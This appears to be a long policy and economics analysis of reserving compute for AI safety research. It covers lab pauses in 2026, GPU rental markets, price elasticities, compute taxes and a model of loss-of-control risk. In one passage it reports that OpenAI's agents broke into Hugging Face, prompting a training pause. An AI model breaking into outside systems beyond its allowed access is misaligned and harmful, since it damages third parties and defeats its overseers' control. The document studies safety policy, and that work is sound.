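Managers can often protect a large run by cutting small experiments. If the run needs 3,500 GPUs, the reservation reduces what capability research has left for everything else from 1,500 GPUs to 500. Borrowed GPUs add the equivalent of 320, so the small experiments have 820, or 45 percent less compute than before. The next model comes out on time, but the one after it may be later or weaker because researchers tested fewer ideas for it.

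Epoch AI estimates that final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. This suggests that when compute is reserved for safety research, managers can usually cut small experiments instead of delaying a final run. The effect of the reservation may therefore not appear until a year later, when nobody connects the two.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

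No lab has published how reserving compute for safety research affects its training schedule. The closest evidence comes from labs that stopped some training for safety reasons in 2026.

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused research-cluster work that let frontier models run code or use tools with internet access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on August 18, describes a further two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI used the pause to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. Other research and work on customer products also continued, according to Fortune (2026).

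OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28. OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1. Neither post gives the dates of the two-week pause or the number of GPUs it freed. The posts also don't give the start date of the hold on the large run, which lasted at least ten days and possibly much longer.

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), a TIME article, reported that the company had shifted resources toward safety. According to The Deep View, Sam Altman told Heath that a significant amount of compute and many researchers had moved to alignment research and monitoring. He did not say how much went to each, and only alignment research would count toward a reservation for safety research. Investigating the hack took little compute. Experts told Fortune that the investigation probably cost between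 $4 million and $15 million, less than 0.1 percent of what OpenAI spent on compute in 2025.

The missing figures make it impossible to say how much compute the pause took from capability research. Suppose the paused reinforcement learning had used 2,000 of the example lab's GPUs. A two-week pause would free 672,000 GPU-hours, as much as the 1,000 reserved GPUs supply in four weeks. Capability research would lose all of that compute if safety researchers used it, but none if it went to smaller capability experiments, which would only change the order of the work.

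A pause can also interrupt the safety research it is meant to help. In August, many jobs involving Astra, OpenAI's next model, were waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment jobs, which implies that some of them had been waiting too. Reserving GPUs would not have prevented the delay, because the shortage was of secure systems.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

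Anthropic's slowdown came at an earlier stage of training, pretraining, in which a new model learns from a very large body of text and other data before reinforcement learning. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage, which StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief would need to copy the model. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

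The delay applies to one model's pretraining, so smaller research projects can continue. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay does not affect the availability of Anthropic's current models.

Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Anthropic had also set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. Neither Mathur nor Scripps News gives an amount of compute.

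A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining other models and would now use the compute for post-training, the later stages that shape a model's behaviour. In that case, the six weeks would be part of a normal cycle. Another commenter thought an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Neither had inside evidence, and a lab could sincerely delay one run for safety while using its chips for another run.

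*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, argues that outsiders can't check the dates either. Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and the company's registration statement of October 26 had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The post does argue that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

Even if a training run does start six weeks late, the model may be finished less than six weeks late. If Anthropic's compute doubles every six months, as its spending recently has, it will have about 17 percent more chips after six weeks. A run that would have taken 90 days if started in November could then take about 77 if it can use the extra chips, so the model would be about four weeks late.

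Anthropic also slowed capability research without moving any compute. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. In Gan's equation, this holds down φ(F), the productivity of research, but doesn't change the compute xK. Safety researchers may use the new model once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use, so they get better tools before capability researchers do.

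### Pauses and reservations on one scale

The research clock is a way to compare a short pause with a permanent reservation. The table's figures for pauses are based on stopping all capability research, which neither company did, so they are upper limits under the model's assumptions.

| Change in the example lab | Delay to the end of the 18-month path |
|---|---|
| All capability research stops for two weeks | 5 days if at the start, 14 if at the end |
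| All capability research stops for six weeks | 15 days if at the start, 42 if at the end |
| 5 points of compute move to safety for good | 18 days |
| 10 points reserved, with idle GPUs lent back | 25 days |
| 10 points reserved, with no lending | 39 days |

The lab loses less research capacity if it pauses early, when it has fewer chips. The reservation takes less compute than a pause at any one time, but it lasts for the whole period. If the total number of GPUs stays fixed, losing 680 of them takes as much compute from capability research every 15 weeks as a complete two-week stop would.

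Mark Chen said that OpenAI had moved 5 to 10 percent of its computing resources from training to safety work. That shift may therefore matter more than the pause that made headlines. If he meant a share of all compute and the company keeps the change, the same calculation gives a delay of 18 to 39 days. But much of that compute went to monitoring, and OpenAI has not said how long the change will last.

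### Whether safety teams keep compute that delays a release

Teams that build models tend to resent a safety review that moves their release date. They object much less to losing 5 percent of the lab's compute, which is a lot for a safety team. Such a trade can benefit both groups, since safety researchers gain compute they could not get elsewhere and capability researchers keep their schedule.

Critics object that safety teams then get compute only while they don't delay anything important, and that the lab gains a reputation for safety while giving up little. Their main example is the Superalignment team, which OpenAI promised enough compute to affect releases and then disbanded within a year. Kahn's investigation for Fortune (2024) reports that members left amid accusations that the company put product launches ahead of safety. OpenAI's refusals of the team's requests for GPUs fit the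 objection, but a general shortage of chips could also explain them.

Capability researchers still lose some time under the bargain. In Gan's model, moving 5 points sets them back 18 days over 18 months. But the loss is spread over hundreds of experiments, so no manager can point to a release that slipped because of it. When a reservation lengthens a 90-day run by 22 days, the delay is visible, and a manager has a strong reason to break the promise.

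Labs delayed releases for safety in 2026. OpenAI put off parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the model's safeguards. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei wrote that the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches.

These delays are weaker evidence that a safety team would keep its reserved compute when a release needed it. Company leaders chose the delays and could end them. OpenAI acted after a public break-in and after finding that Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks, whereas a team that needs 1,000 GPUs for ordinary interpretability research has no emergency to cite. OpenAI's leaders also protected the nearest releases. Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the slowdown would affect later ones, according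 to 刘 (2026), *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*.

According to the same report, some readers suspect that labs could use safety to explain a training run that was going badly. That suspicion applies more to a pause announced by a lab's leaders, who control both the reason and the timing, than to a reservation with a fixed size and start date.

Under the model clause, a lab that withholds reserved GPUs before a release owes them in the next quarter. The lab can then postpone safety research without cancelling it, except for tests whose results it needs to decide whether to release the model. The lab should have no right to postpone those tests.

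### Rivals that do not slow down

OpenAI slowed down first. Around the same time, Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Meta was speeding up, according to the headline of PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. Anthropic announced a delay three and a half months later.

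Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, citing the problem of one developer pausing alone. A summary published by Fudan University describes a report with a similar argument, that a lab that stops alone falls behind technically and commercially and achieves much less for safety than labs that stop together.

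A reservation slows a lab far less than a full stop, but the lab could still lose its lead. Amodei wrote that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A 25-day delay would use up about a quarter of a three-month lead, and a lab with a two-week lead would fall behind. Gan represents the rival only as a deadline, which lets the lab reach each capability level up to 12 months late. The model therefore can't be used to estimate how a rival would respond.

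The rival also limits how much the reservation slows AI development as a whole. Suppose the example lab leads by two weeks and the reservation delays its model by 25 days. If the rival keeps its pace, the world gets the new capability only two weeks later. If the lab was already behind, the reservation doesn't delay the world's first such model. Safety researchers get their GPUs in both cases, and if they publish their results, the rival can use them too.

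A lab's pace may affect how fast its rivals move. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, goes further and argues that Anthropic's pursuit of superintelligence induces other companies to race for it too. If so, a leader that slows down relieves some of the pressure on its rivals. Nobody has measured this effect, and a rival could equally see the slowdown as a chance to overtake.

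A lab worried about its competitive position could make its promise depend on what other labs do. The report described in Fudan's summary proposes a pause that would take effect only if frontier labs in several countries stopped together and could verify each other's compliance. Tech Trenches dismissed an earlier conditional offer from Anthropic as "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. The lab can avoid this objection by promising the first 10 points unconditionally and attaching conditions only to larger cuts in capability research. The first 10 points would delay capability training by about 25 days.

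## Whether a reservation holds when demand responds to price

If the stock of chips is fixed, reserving 10 percent of the example lab's compute takes 6.8 points from capability research after lending. Over a longer period, the stock can grow and users can change their plans. A reservation makes the remaining compute scarcer and raises its price, so some buyers use less and suppliers have a reason to provide more.

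When prices rise, safety researchers keep their reserved compute if the lab promised them GPUs and enforces the promise, but they can lose much of it if the lab promised them money. A reservation also aims to reduce capability training, but that training shrinks by less than the size of the reservation, and in some cases hardly at all.

### How a market divides the loss

Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one percent, given here without its sign. Let D be the elasticity of other buyers' demand and S the elasticity of supply. Suppose buyers rent 100 units of compute, and a new rule withdraws q units for safety research.

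1. The price rises by P percent.
2. Other buyers, who had 100 units, cut their use by D × P units.
3. Suppliers add S × P units.
4. The cuts and the new supply must together provide the q units, so D × P + S × P = q, and P = q / (D + S).

Other buyers therefore lose D × P, or

q × D / (D + S),

and new supply covers the rest. With q = 10 and D = 1.1, they lose 8.5 units if S is 0.2 and 3.5 units if S is 2.

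With 40 percent of the reservation idle and a lending efficiency of 0.8, as before, lending returns 3.2 units. Only 6.8 units then have to come from the market, and the losses fall to 5.8 and 2.4.

| Demand elasticity D | Supply elasticity S | Price rise without lending | Others lose, without lending | Others lose, with lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 (fixed stock) | 9.1% | 10 | 6.8 |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 7.7% | 8.5 | 5.8 |
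| 1.1 | 2 | 3.2% | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 20% | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4.3% | 1.3 | 0.9 |

Buyers who hardly respond to price keep more of their compute but pay much more for it. With D at 0.3 and S at 0.2, the price has to rise 20 percent before the market releases 10 units.

The formula assumes a competitive market in which the price moves until supply equals demand, and it is accurate only for small changes. It treats all compute as interchangeable. It also assumes that safety researchers take their 10 units at any price and would not have rented them otherwise. If they would have rented 4 of them anyway, the rule withdraws only 6.

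The lending figures assume that an interruptible hour is worth 80 percent of a firm one, a discount that covers only the work lost to interruptions. A borrower with a deadline may value an interruptible hour less. If borrowers value it at half a firm hour, lending returns 2 units instead of 3.2, and other buyers lose 6.8 or 2.8.

In a shortage, people will pay a lot even for GPU time they might lose. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks GPU rentals, reports that customers competed to pay $14 an hour for B200s on Amazon's spot market, where Amazon can take the chips back. B200s had rented for just under $5 an hour in January, according to Silicon Data's figures in *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian news article.

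The formula gives the total loss of compute but not how that loss is split among buyers. Suppose half of the other demand is for training, with an elasticity of 0.3, and half is for serving customers, with an elasticity of 1.9. The average is still 1.1, so with S at 0.2 the total loss is still 8.5 units. But training loses only 1.2 of them, and customer services lose 7.3. If labs will buy compute for training at almost any price, a reservation that works through prices barely reduces training. Someone who wants less capability training needs a rule that takes the compute from training directly.

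### How buyers respond to price

The value of 1.1 for D comes from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which studies the market for language models. Customers in this market pay per token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. The paper uses data from OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach hundreds of models. Several companies often sell access to the same open model at different prices. The paper compares how many tokens each company sold from day to day as prices changed, which holds the quality of the model constant.

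The two estimates were 1.08 and 1.11. A simpler comparison that ignored differences between models gave 0.55, probably because better models cost more and are also used more.

These numbers overstate how much total demand responds to price. When one company raises its price, a developer can buy the same model from another, so the first company's sales fall but total use may not. Demirer and colleagues consider total demand substantially less elastic. OpenRouter's software also chooses the seller for some customers, partly by price, so some of the measured response comes from an algorithm. The estimates cover only days, so they exclude slower responses, such as a firm redesigning its products around cheaper models, which might take months.

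*State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, although businesses with essential tasks pay high prices while hobbyists move to cheaper models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) similarly describes independent developers as highly price-sensitive, and robots and self-driving cars, which need answers continuously, as less so. It argues that as the less sensitive uses grow, a given loss of supply will raise prices more.

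Demand for GPUs should respond less to price than demand for tokens does, since chips are only part of what a token costs. If GPU rental makes up half of the token price, a 10 percent rise in rents raises that price by 5 percent. With a token elasticity of 1.1, token use then falls by 5.5 percent, so the elasticity of demand for GPUs is 0.55. For Anthropic it could be lower still, at 0.16 by the same calculation, because serving customers cost the company about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026.

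Demand for training compute depends on budgets, investors and rivals more than on token prices, so none of the above measures it. A start-up that spends a fixed sum on GPUs has an elasticity of exactly 1, because it rents half as many when the price doubles. A large lab in a close race may cut almost everything else before it cuts training. SemiAnalysis calls current demand "relatively inelastic (for now)" and argues that AI tools return five to ten times their cost, so prices could rise a long way before users cut back. The firm helps labs find GPUs and sells price data, so it benefits from a busy market. But GPU rental prices did rise in 2026 without an obvious fall in use.

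### GPU rents and chip supply in 2026

Older chips usually become cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, but in 2026 they became more expensive. The cloud company Nebius raised its prices from October 1, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

| Price per GPU-hour | Chip | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year contracts, from SemiAnalysis | H100 | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) |
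| Silicon Data's rental rates | H100 | just under $2 (January 2026) | close to $3 (August 2026) |
| Silicon Data's rental rates | B200 | just under $5 (January 2026) | $5.50 to $5.80 (August 2026) |
| Nebius, on demand | H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 (from October 2026) |
| Nebius, on demand | B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 (from October 2026) |

The size of the increase in GPU rents is uncertain. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives rises since January of 160 percent for the H200, 120 percent for the B200 and 35 percent for the H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 143, 111 and 54 percent. Both articles cite the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which used figures from Ornn Data. Asianet adds that rents were 9 to 143 percent above what they would be if a GPU lost value evenly over six years. The Russian article may therefore be reporting that comparison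 as the rise since January.

Rents also didn't rise steadily. In Ornn's data, H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23 percent below their January level during the first quarter and began recovering in April or May. Contract prices reported by SemiAnalysis rose that quarter, probably because long contracts and short rentals are partly separate markets.

Supply responded slowly. SemiAnalysis reports that by March 2026 customers had booked all the capacity due to come into service before August or September. When it asked providers for as few as 64 H100s or H200s, half had none left. Factories that make advanced processors and memory were also short of capacity. Memory became so expensive that server makers raised their prices by even more, and some data-centre operators delayed or abandoned projects. In the short run, the boom in demand therefore reduced the new supply from those operators.

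In June 2026, Tuhin Srivastava, chief executive of Baseten, which runs AI models for other companies, said that an order of 1,000 GPUs would take 12 to 15 months to arrive. A lab that wanted to replace that many would face the same delay. According to Wallstreetcn's *NVIDIA B200 Lease Rates Set to Double* (2026), he also said that his suppliers would charge about 94 percent more for B200s when contracts came up for renewal in October. Tunguz's *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029.

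These limits suggest that the supply elasticity is closer to 0.2 than to 2 for about a year, although neither value is estimated from data. Over several years, new factories and power plants could raise it substantially.

### One lab in a larger market

A lab that reserves compute for safety usually has no internal price it can raise when compute is scarce. Weitzman noted in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that firms almost never use prices to allocate resources among their divisions. Ford and General Motors had tried it on a limited scale about a decade earlier, then returned to ordinary planning. Shortages in a lab therefore lead to longer queues and refused requests, and managers decide whether these justify buying more chips.

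On the first day, the example lab can't add any chips, so S is zero and capability research loses the equivalent of 680 GPUs after lending. If supply later responds with an elasticity of 0.2, the loss falls to about 575 GPUs, and with an elasticity of 2 it falls to about 240.

The new chips arrive too late to help much on an 18-month path. Suppose capability research loses 6.8 points of compute for the first 12 months and 2.4 points after that. In Gan's model of research progress, the lab finishes about 17 days late, compared with 25 if no extra chips ever arrive. Multi-year contracts signed before the reservation also make it hard to adjust sooner.

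Only chips the lab buys because of the reservation count as new supply, since chips it had already planned to buy would otherwise have gone to other teams.

The lab could instead rent 680 GPUs immediately, if it can find them. At Nebius's October price for on-demand H100s, they would cost about $27 million a year. Capability research would then lose no compute, but other rental customers would. If D is 1.1 and S is 0.2 in the rental market, those customers would lose about 575 GPUs, and new supply would provide the other 105.

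When a lab rents extra chips, the customers who lose access to them might be a rival lab, a university or a company that translates documents. The lab can give its safety researchers all the compute it promised and keep training at full speed, while those customers get less. This is a good outcome for someone who only wants more safety research, but someone who wants AI training to slow down would need to know who lost the chips, which even the lab doesn't know.

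### How cheap idle time fills the cluster

Lending reserved GPUs creates new demand for them. At first, borrowers run jobs that were already waiting. Once researchers learn that 400 GPUs are often available, they plan experiments they would not have run at the full price.

Suppose a firm GPU-hour costs a team $3 of its internal budget, and teams would want 200 GPUs of interruptible time at that same price. With an elasticity of 1.1, they want 400 at about $1.60 and more than 1,400 at 50 cents. If the time is free, they want to run every job that has any value. The lab has 400 GPUs to lend, so any price below about $1.60 produces a queue.

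The same thing happens outside labs. *State of AI* found that when some models became very cheap, people used them for many more tasks and consumed more tokens in total. Economists call this the Jevons paradox when use grows so much that total consumption of a resource rises even though each task needs less of it. Demirer and colleagues doubt that it applies to language models in the short run. That dispute doesn't affect the case of a lab's free GPUs, because their price falls to zero and the supply is small.

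Borrowers can use safety researchers' idle GPUs without harming anyone, but then the cluster never has a free GPU. When a safety researcher submits a job for 200 GPUs, the lab has to stop other people's work or make the researcher wait. If borrowers' jobs last ten days on average and end at random times, it takes about a week for 200 of the 400 lent GPUs to become free.

A promise to keep reserved GPUs available to safety researchers at all times depends on automatic eviction, which gets them the GPUs within minutes. Otherwise, they have to wait in a queue. SemiAnalysis found that customers who held on-demand GPUs in early 2026 refused to return them even after prices rose, and some divided their clusters and sublet the parts. Capability teams have the same reason to keep borrowed GPUs, so they may also be reluctant to return them.

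Charging for idle time would keep the least useful jobs out and shorten the queue, but it wouldn't restore the guarantee, because all 400 GPUs in the example are busy even at $1.60. A lab that wants the reservation to slow training could charge more. At $3, about 200 of the GPUs stay idle.

### Promising a quantity, a budget or a discount

How much compute safety researchers keep when GPU rental prices rise depends on the form of the promise made to them. The table compares five promises that each provide 1,000 H100s for a year, or 8.76 million GPU-hours, when the price is $2 per GPU-hour. In the three promises that offer a discount or a fixed price, safety researchers have $8.76 million of their own to spend.

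| Promise | GPUs at $2 | GPUs at $3 | GPUs at $4 | Lab's cost at $2, $3 and $4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 reserved GPUs | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $17.5, $26.3 and $35.0 million |
| A budget of $17.5 million | 1,000 | 667 | 500 | $17.5 million |
| Half off the market price | 1,000 | 667 | 500 | $8.8 million |
| $1 off the market price | 1,000 | 500 | 333 | $8.8, $4.4 and $2.9 million |
| A fixed price of $1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | $8.8, $17.5 and $26.3 million |

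A percentage discount doesn't protect safety researchers from rising GPU rental prices, because researchers with a fixed budget lose the same fraction of their GPUs as they would without the discount. A discount of $1 an hour is worse, because it covers half of the price at $2 but only a quarter at $4. A fixed price works as well as a reservation if the lab can't refuse to sell at that price. Discounts also give other teams a reason to relabel their work as safety research.

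Money has an advantage over a reservation when prices fall. If H100s dropped to $1 an hour, the budget would pay for 2,000 of them, while the reservation would still provide 1,000. Researchers with money can also spend less on GPUs and more on data or salaries, which a reservation doesn't allow.

Weitzman's paper helps to decide when a fixed quantity is worth its uncertain cost. He considered an organisation that wants to control one activity and can either order an amount or set a price and let others respond. The two methods have the same result if the organisation knows all the costs and benefits, but they differ if costs are uncertain. Pizer (1997) explains in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited* that setting a price fixes what the last unit costs but leaves the amount uncertain, while setting a quantity fixes the amount but leaves the cost of the last unit uncertain.

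Suppose the lab expects that at 1,000 GPUs, one more GPU-hour of safety research is worth $2 and costs the rest of the lab $2. It can order the other teams to give up 1,000 GPUs, or pay them $2 from an internal account for each GPU-hour they give up. The cost per GPU-hour then turns out to be $1 higher than expected. The cost of giving up the last GPU falls by $1 an hour for every 250 fewer GPUs the teams give up, so at a price of $2 they supply 750.

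| Value of one more safety GPU-hour | Best amount after the surprise | Amount with a $2 price | Amount with a fixed quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises by $1 for every 1,000 GPUs lost | 800 | 750 | 1,000 |
| Rises by $1 for every 50 GPUs lost | 958 | 750 | 1,000 |

Setting a price for compute gets closer to the best amount for safety research when the value of an additional GPU changes little with the number already allocated. Reserving a fixed quantity gets closer when losing a few GPUs does a lot of harm. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) states the general rule for pollution control, which is that a price is better than a quantity if the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, and worse if it is steeper.

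His original paper gives the extreme case of an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Offering airlines a price might attract too few planes, which would be a disaster, so it is better to order the flights even if some airlines could have provided them more cheaply.

A lab can't delay a safety test that must finish before a model's release, and it can't run an experiment that needs 1,024 GPUs at once on 900. But if it has a hundred small interpretability projects, it could delay the least promising ten without losing much. A lab could therefore reserve enough GPUs for its essential tests and largest experiments, and give safety researchers a budget to buy compute for the rest.

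A budget fixes total spending rather than the price of an hour, so it isn't exactly one of Weitzman's prices. Like a price, though, it doesn't guarantee an amount of compute, which is a weakness when the amount matters most. But a reserved quantity also becomes harder to defend as rents rise. If the rent on an H100 goes from $2 to $3 an hour, 1,000 reserved GPUs could earn the lab another $8.8 million a year elsewhere, which gives a manager more reason to ask for them back.

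### Researchers who live on grants

Safety researchers outside the labs usually have a budget but no compute reservation. The UK's AI Security Institute funds many of them through its Alignment Project. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* that the fund had more than £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. If the full £27 million went to those projects, the average grant would be about £450,000, to cover salaries as well as compute.

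A team that set aside $100,000 for H100s at Nebius could buy about 26,000 GPU-hours in September 2026 and 22,200 in October. A 17 percent price increase cut the team's compute by 14 percent within a day. The increase would not have affected a large lab with a multi-year contract. SemiAnalysis reports that the biggest buyers sign for four or five years, while short rentals come largely from leftover capacity. A team with a one- or two-year grant cannot easily sign contracts that long.

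A grant may not buy any GPU time when providers have sold out. On-demand providers change their prices only occasionally, so in a shortage they turn customers away before they charge more. Market prices then understate how hard compute is to get, and raising grants in line with those prices would not fully solve the shortage for grantees.

Grants of GPU-hours would protect safety projects from price rises in the same way that a reservation protects researchers inside a lab. A funder could book capacity for a year and assign hours to projects, but it would then bear the risk that prices fall or that projects need fewer hours than it booked. The Alignment Project offers access to computing infrastructure as well as money, and its supporters include Amazon Web Services, which rents out GPUs.

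Grants for outside researchers do little to slow capability training. When a university team rents GPUs with money OpenAI contributed, OpenAI still has all its own chips. The team's demand raises GPU rental prices very slightly for everyone, so the most price-sensitive customers cut back.

### A tax on GPUs

Jones, an economist at Stanford, ended a 2025 paper on the dangers of AI by asking whether governments should tax GPUs and use the revenue to fund safety research, a question he left for further study. In the paper, he calculated how much it would be worth spending to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average was 8.1 percent of GDP a year, even with no value placed on future generations. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was too small or too hard to reduce.

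Even a modest tax would raise a lot compared with current grants. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. If the company didn't cut back, a 10 percent tax on that spending would raise $556 million in one quarter, more than ten times the Alignment Project fund.

The tax could serve both aims. Suppose a government charges other buyers t percent of the price and spends all the revenue on compute for safety research, which it exempts. The revenue buys about t units out of 100. Buyers now pay the market price plus the tax, so by the same steps as before, they lose about

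t × D(1 + S) / (D + S).

| Elasticities | Others lose if 10 units come from a reservation | Others lose if a 10% tax pays for them |
|---|---|---|
| D = 1.1, S = 0.2 | 8.5 | 10.2 |
| D = 1.1, S = 2 | 3.5 | 10.6 |
| D = 0.3, S = 0.2 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| D = 0.3, S = 2 | 1.3 | 3.9 |

With the tax, if demand has an elasticity near 1, other buyers lose about as much compute as safety research gains, however easily suppliers can expand. The tax reduces other buyers' demand by about as much as safety researchers add, so the price suppliers receive barely changes and they build little extra. A reservation without a tax raises that price, so suppliers build new chips that replace part of what other buyers lose. If buyers hardly respond to price, however, the tax doesn't reduce their demand much.

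A percentage tax also protects safety researchers from rising rents. When the price of a GPU-hour doubles, the revenue from each taxed hour doubles too, so it still buys about the same number of hours. The revenue from a fixed dollar tax per chip would buy fewer hours as prices rose, just as a fixed budget would.

A national tax would apply to every lab in the country. Jones compares the race between labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab keeps going because stopping alone would not stop the others (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2026). A lab that pays the same tax as its domestic rivals doesn't fall behind them, though it could still fall behind foreign labs.

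Many economists dislike taxes on equipment that businesses use to produce other things. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares a compute tax to a tariff and argues that anyone who cares about output should avoid it. ITIF, a technology policy institute, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that automation creates growth and jobs and that governments should retrain workers instead of slowing AI. Its argument is about employment and doesn't settle whether safety research deserves public money, but it is relevant to the cost, because the tax would fall on hospitals and translators as well as on frontier training.

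*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Eyal and Arbel, 2025) describes current investment in safety as anemic and argues that tax policy could become a powerful tool for safer AI. Research that Gan cites, however, finds that taxes fall short when developers disagree about the risk. A developer who expects large profits and little danger can pay the tax and train as planned.

The result also depends on whether the government taxes owning GPUs or using them, a distinction Albrecht takes from the economists Korinek and Lockwood. A lab pays an ownership tax even when its GPUs are idle, so it has a stronger reason to lend them out. A tax on use makes leaving GPUs idle cheaper than running another marginal experiment, so fewer new jobs would fill the safety team's unused GPUs.

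## Deciding whether customers or capability research should give up the compute

The example lab can take the 1,000 GPUs for safety research from customers or from capability research. Someone who wants capability training to slow down will take them from capability research. Someone who only wants to make a catastrophe less likely needs to know which choice improves safety more for the same loss of service to customers. Gan compares the two in his working paper on allocating frontier compute. His main case favours taking the GPUs from customers, but the result reverses under other assumptions that the evidence allows.

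### How the model works

The model follows one lab along the same 18-month path as the research clock. The lab starts with the example cluster's split of 50 percent of compute for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later AI model less likely to cause a catastrophe in which people permanently lose control over AI.

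A regulator chooses the compute split that makes a catastrophe least likely, within two limits. A service budget limits the value customers may lose, in the main case to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. A deadline limits the delay in reaching any level of capability to 12 months, because a rival might overtake the lab if the delay were longer.

Customers lose something whether they or capability research give up the GPUs. Taking GPUs from customers immediately reduces their service, while taking them from capability research makes customers wait longer for better AI systems. The second option also delays the point in the model when capability research stops and customers can use its GPUs.

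Gan wrote the paper alone, using Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code. The risk figures come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which gives them "for the sake of example" and says its authors are highly uncertain about the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment. Nobody has estimated these figures from data, so the model's percentages are useful for comparing policies but aren't forecasts.

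### The main equations

Let x, s and i be the shares of compute that go to capability research, safety research and customers, so that

x + s + i = 1.

Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 on the timetable that the research clock gives. Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and grows each month by

0.086 × [½ + ½ × √(s / 0.05)].

When safety research gets its usual 5 percent of the compute, half of what the lab learns about safety comes from work that needs no compute of its own, such as studying its models in use. The other half depends on the safety compute and has diminishing returns, so tripling the share to 15 percent speeds up learning overall by only 37 percent.

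The hazard, or the monthly rate at which a catastrophe happens, is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S).

Here h(F) is the danger of having a model of capability F in use for a month, and k(F) is the danger of training a stronger model, per unit of capability gained. Slower progress means more months with dangerous models in use, but it doesn't change the total danger from training stronger ones. The factor e^(−S) shrinks both dangers, so each 0.69 added to S halves them. Adding up the hazard over the path gives H, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, H is 1.39 and the probability is 75 percent.

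Gan chose 0.086 so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the probability to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project gave 40 percent for a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The model's estimate of how much safety research achieves therefore depends on Gan's interpretation of an illustrative number.

The value of customers' services is the square root of the product of model quality and customers' compute, so doubling their compute raises that value by 41 percent. If their share of compute falls from 45 percent to i for the whole path, they lose 1 − √(i / 0.45) of the value. In the example cluster, taking 1,000 GPUs from customers cuts their share to 35 percent, and they lose 11.8 percent. Gan's 11.5 percent budget allows a slightly smaller reservation, which raises the safety share to 14.8 percent.

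### One more unit of safety compute from each source

Suppose the GPUs for that increase came from the customers' share. Capability research then has 5,000 GPUs, safety research has about 1,480 and customers have 3,520, and the lab wants another 100 for safety.

Moving a hundred GPUs from customers to safety research makes safety knowledge grow a little faster without delaying capability progress. Taking them from capability research instead adds the same knowledge and also postpones the end of the capability path by about three days. The delay gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model arrives, but the lab also spends longer at each level of capability with a model that could already cause a catastrophe. In the main case, the extra research time removes more than five times as much hazard as the longer exposure adds, so taking the GPUs from capability research cuts 25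 percent more hazard than taking them from customers.

They may also take more services away from customers. The table shows Gan's results as percentages of the services customers would have had over the 18 months.

| Source of 100 more safety GPUs | Fall in catastrophe probability | Services lost | Fall per 1% of services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
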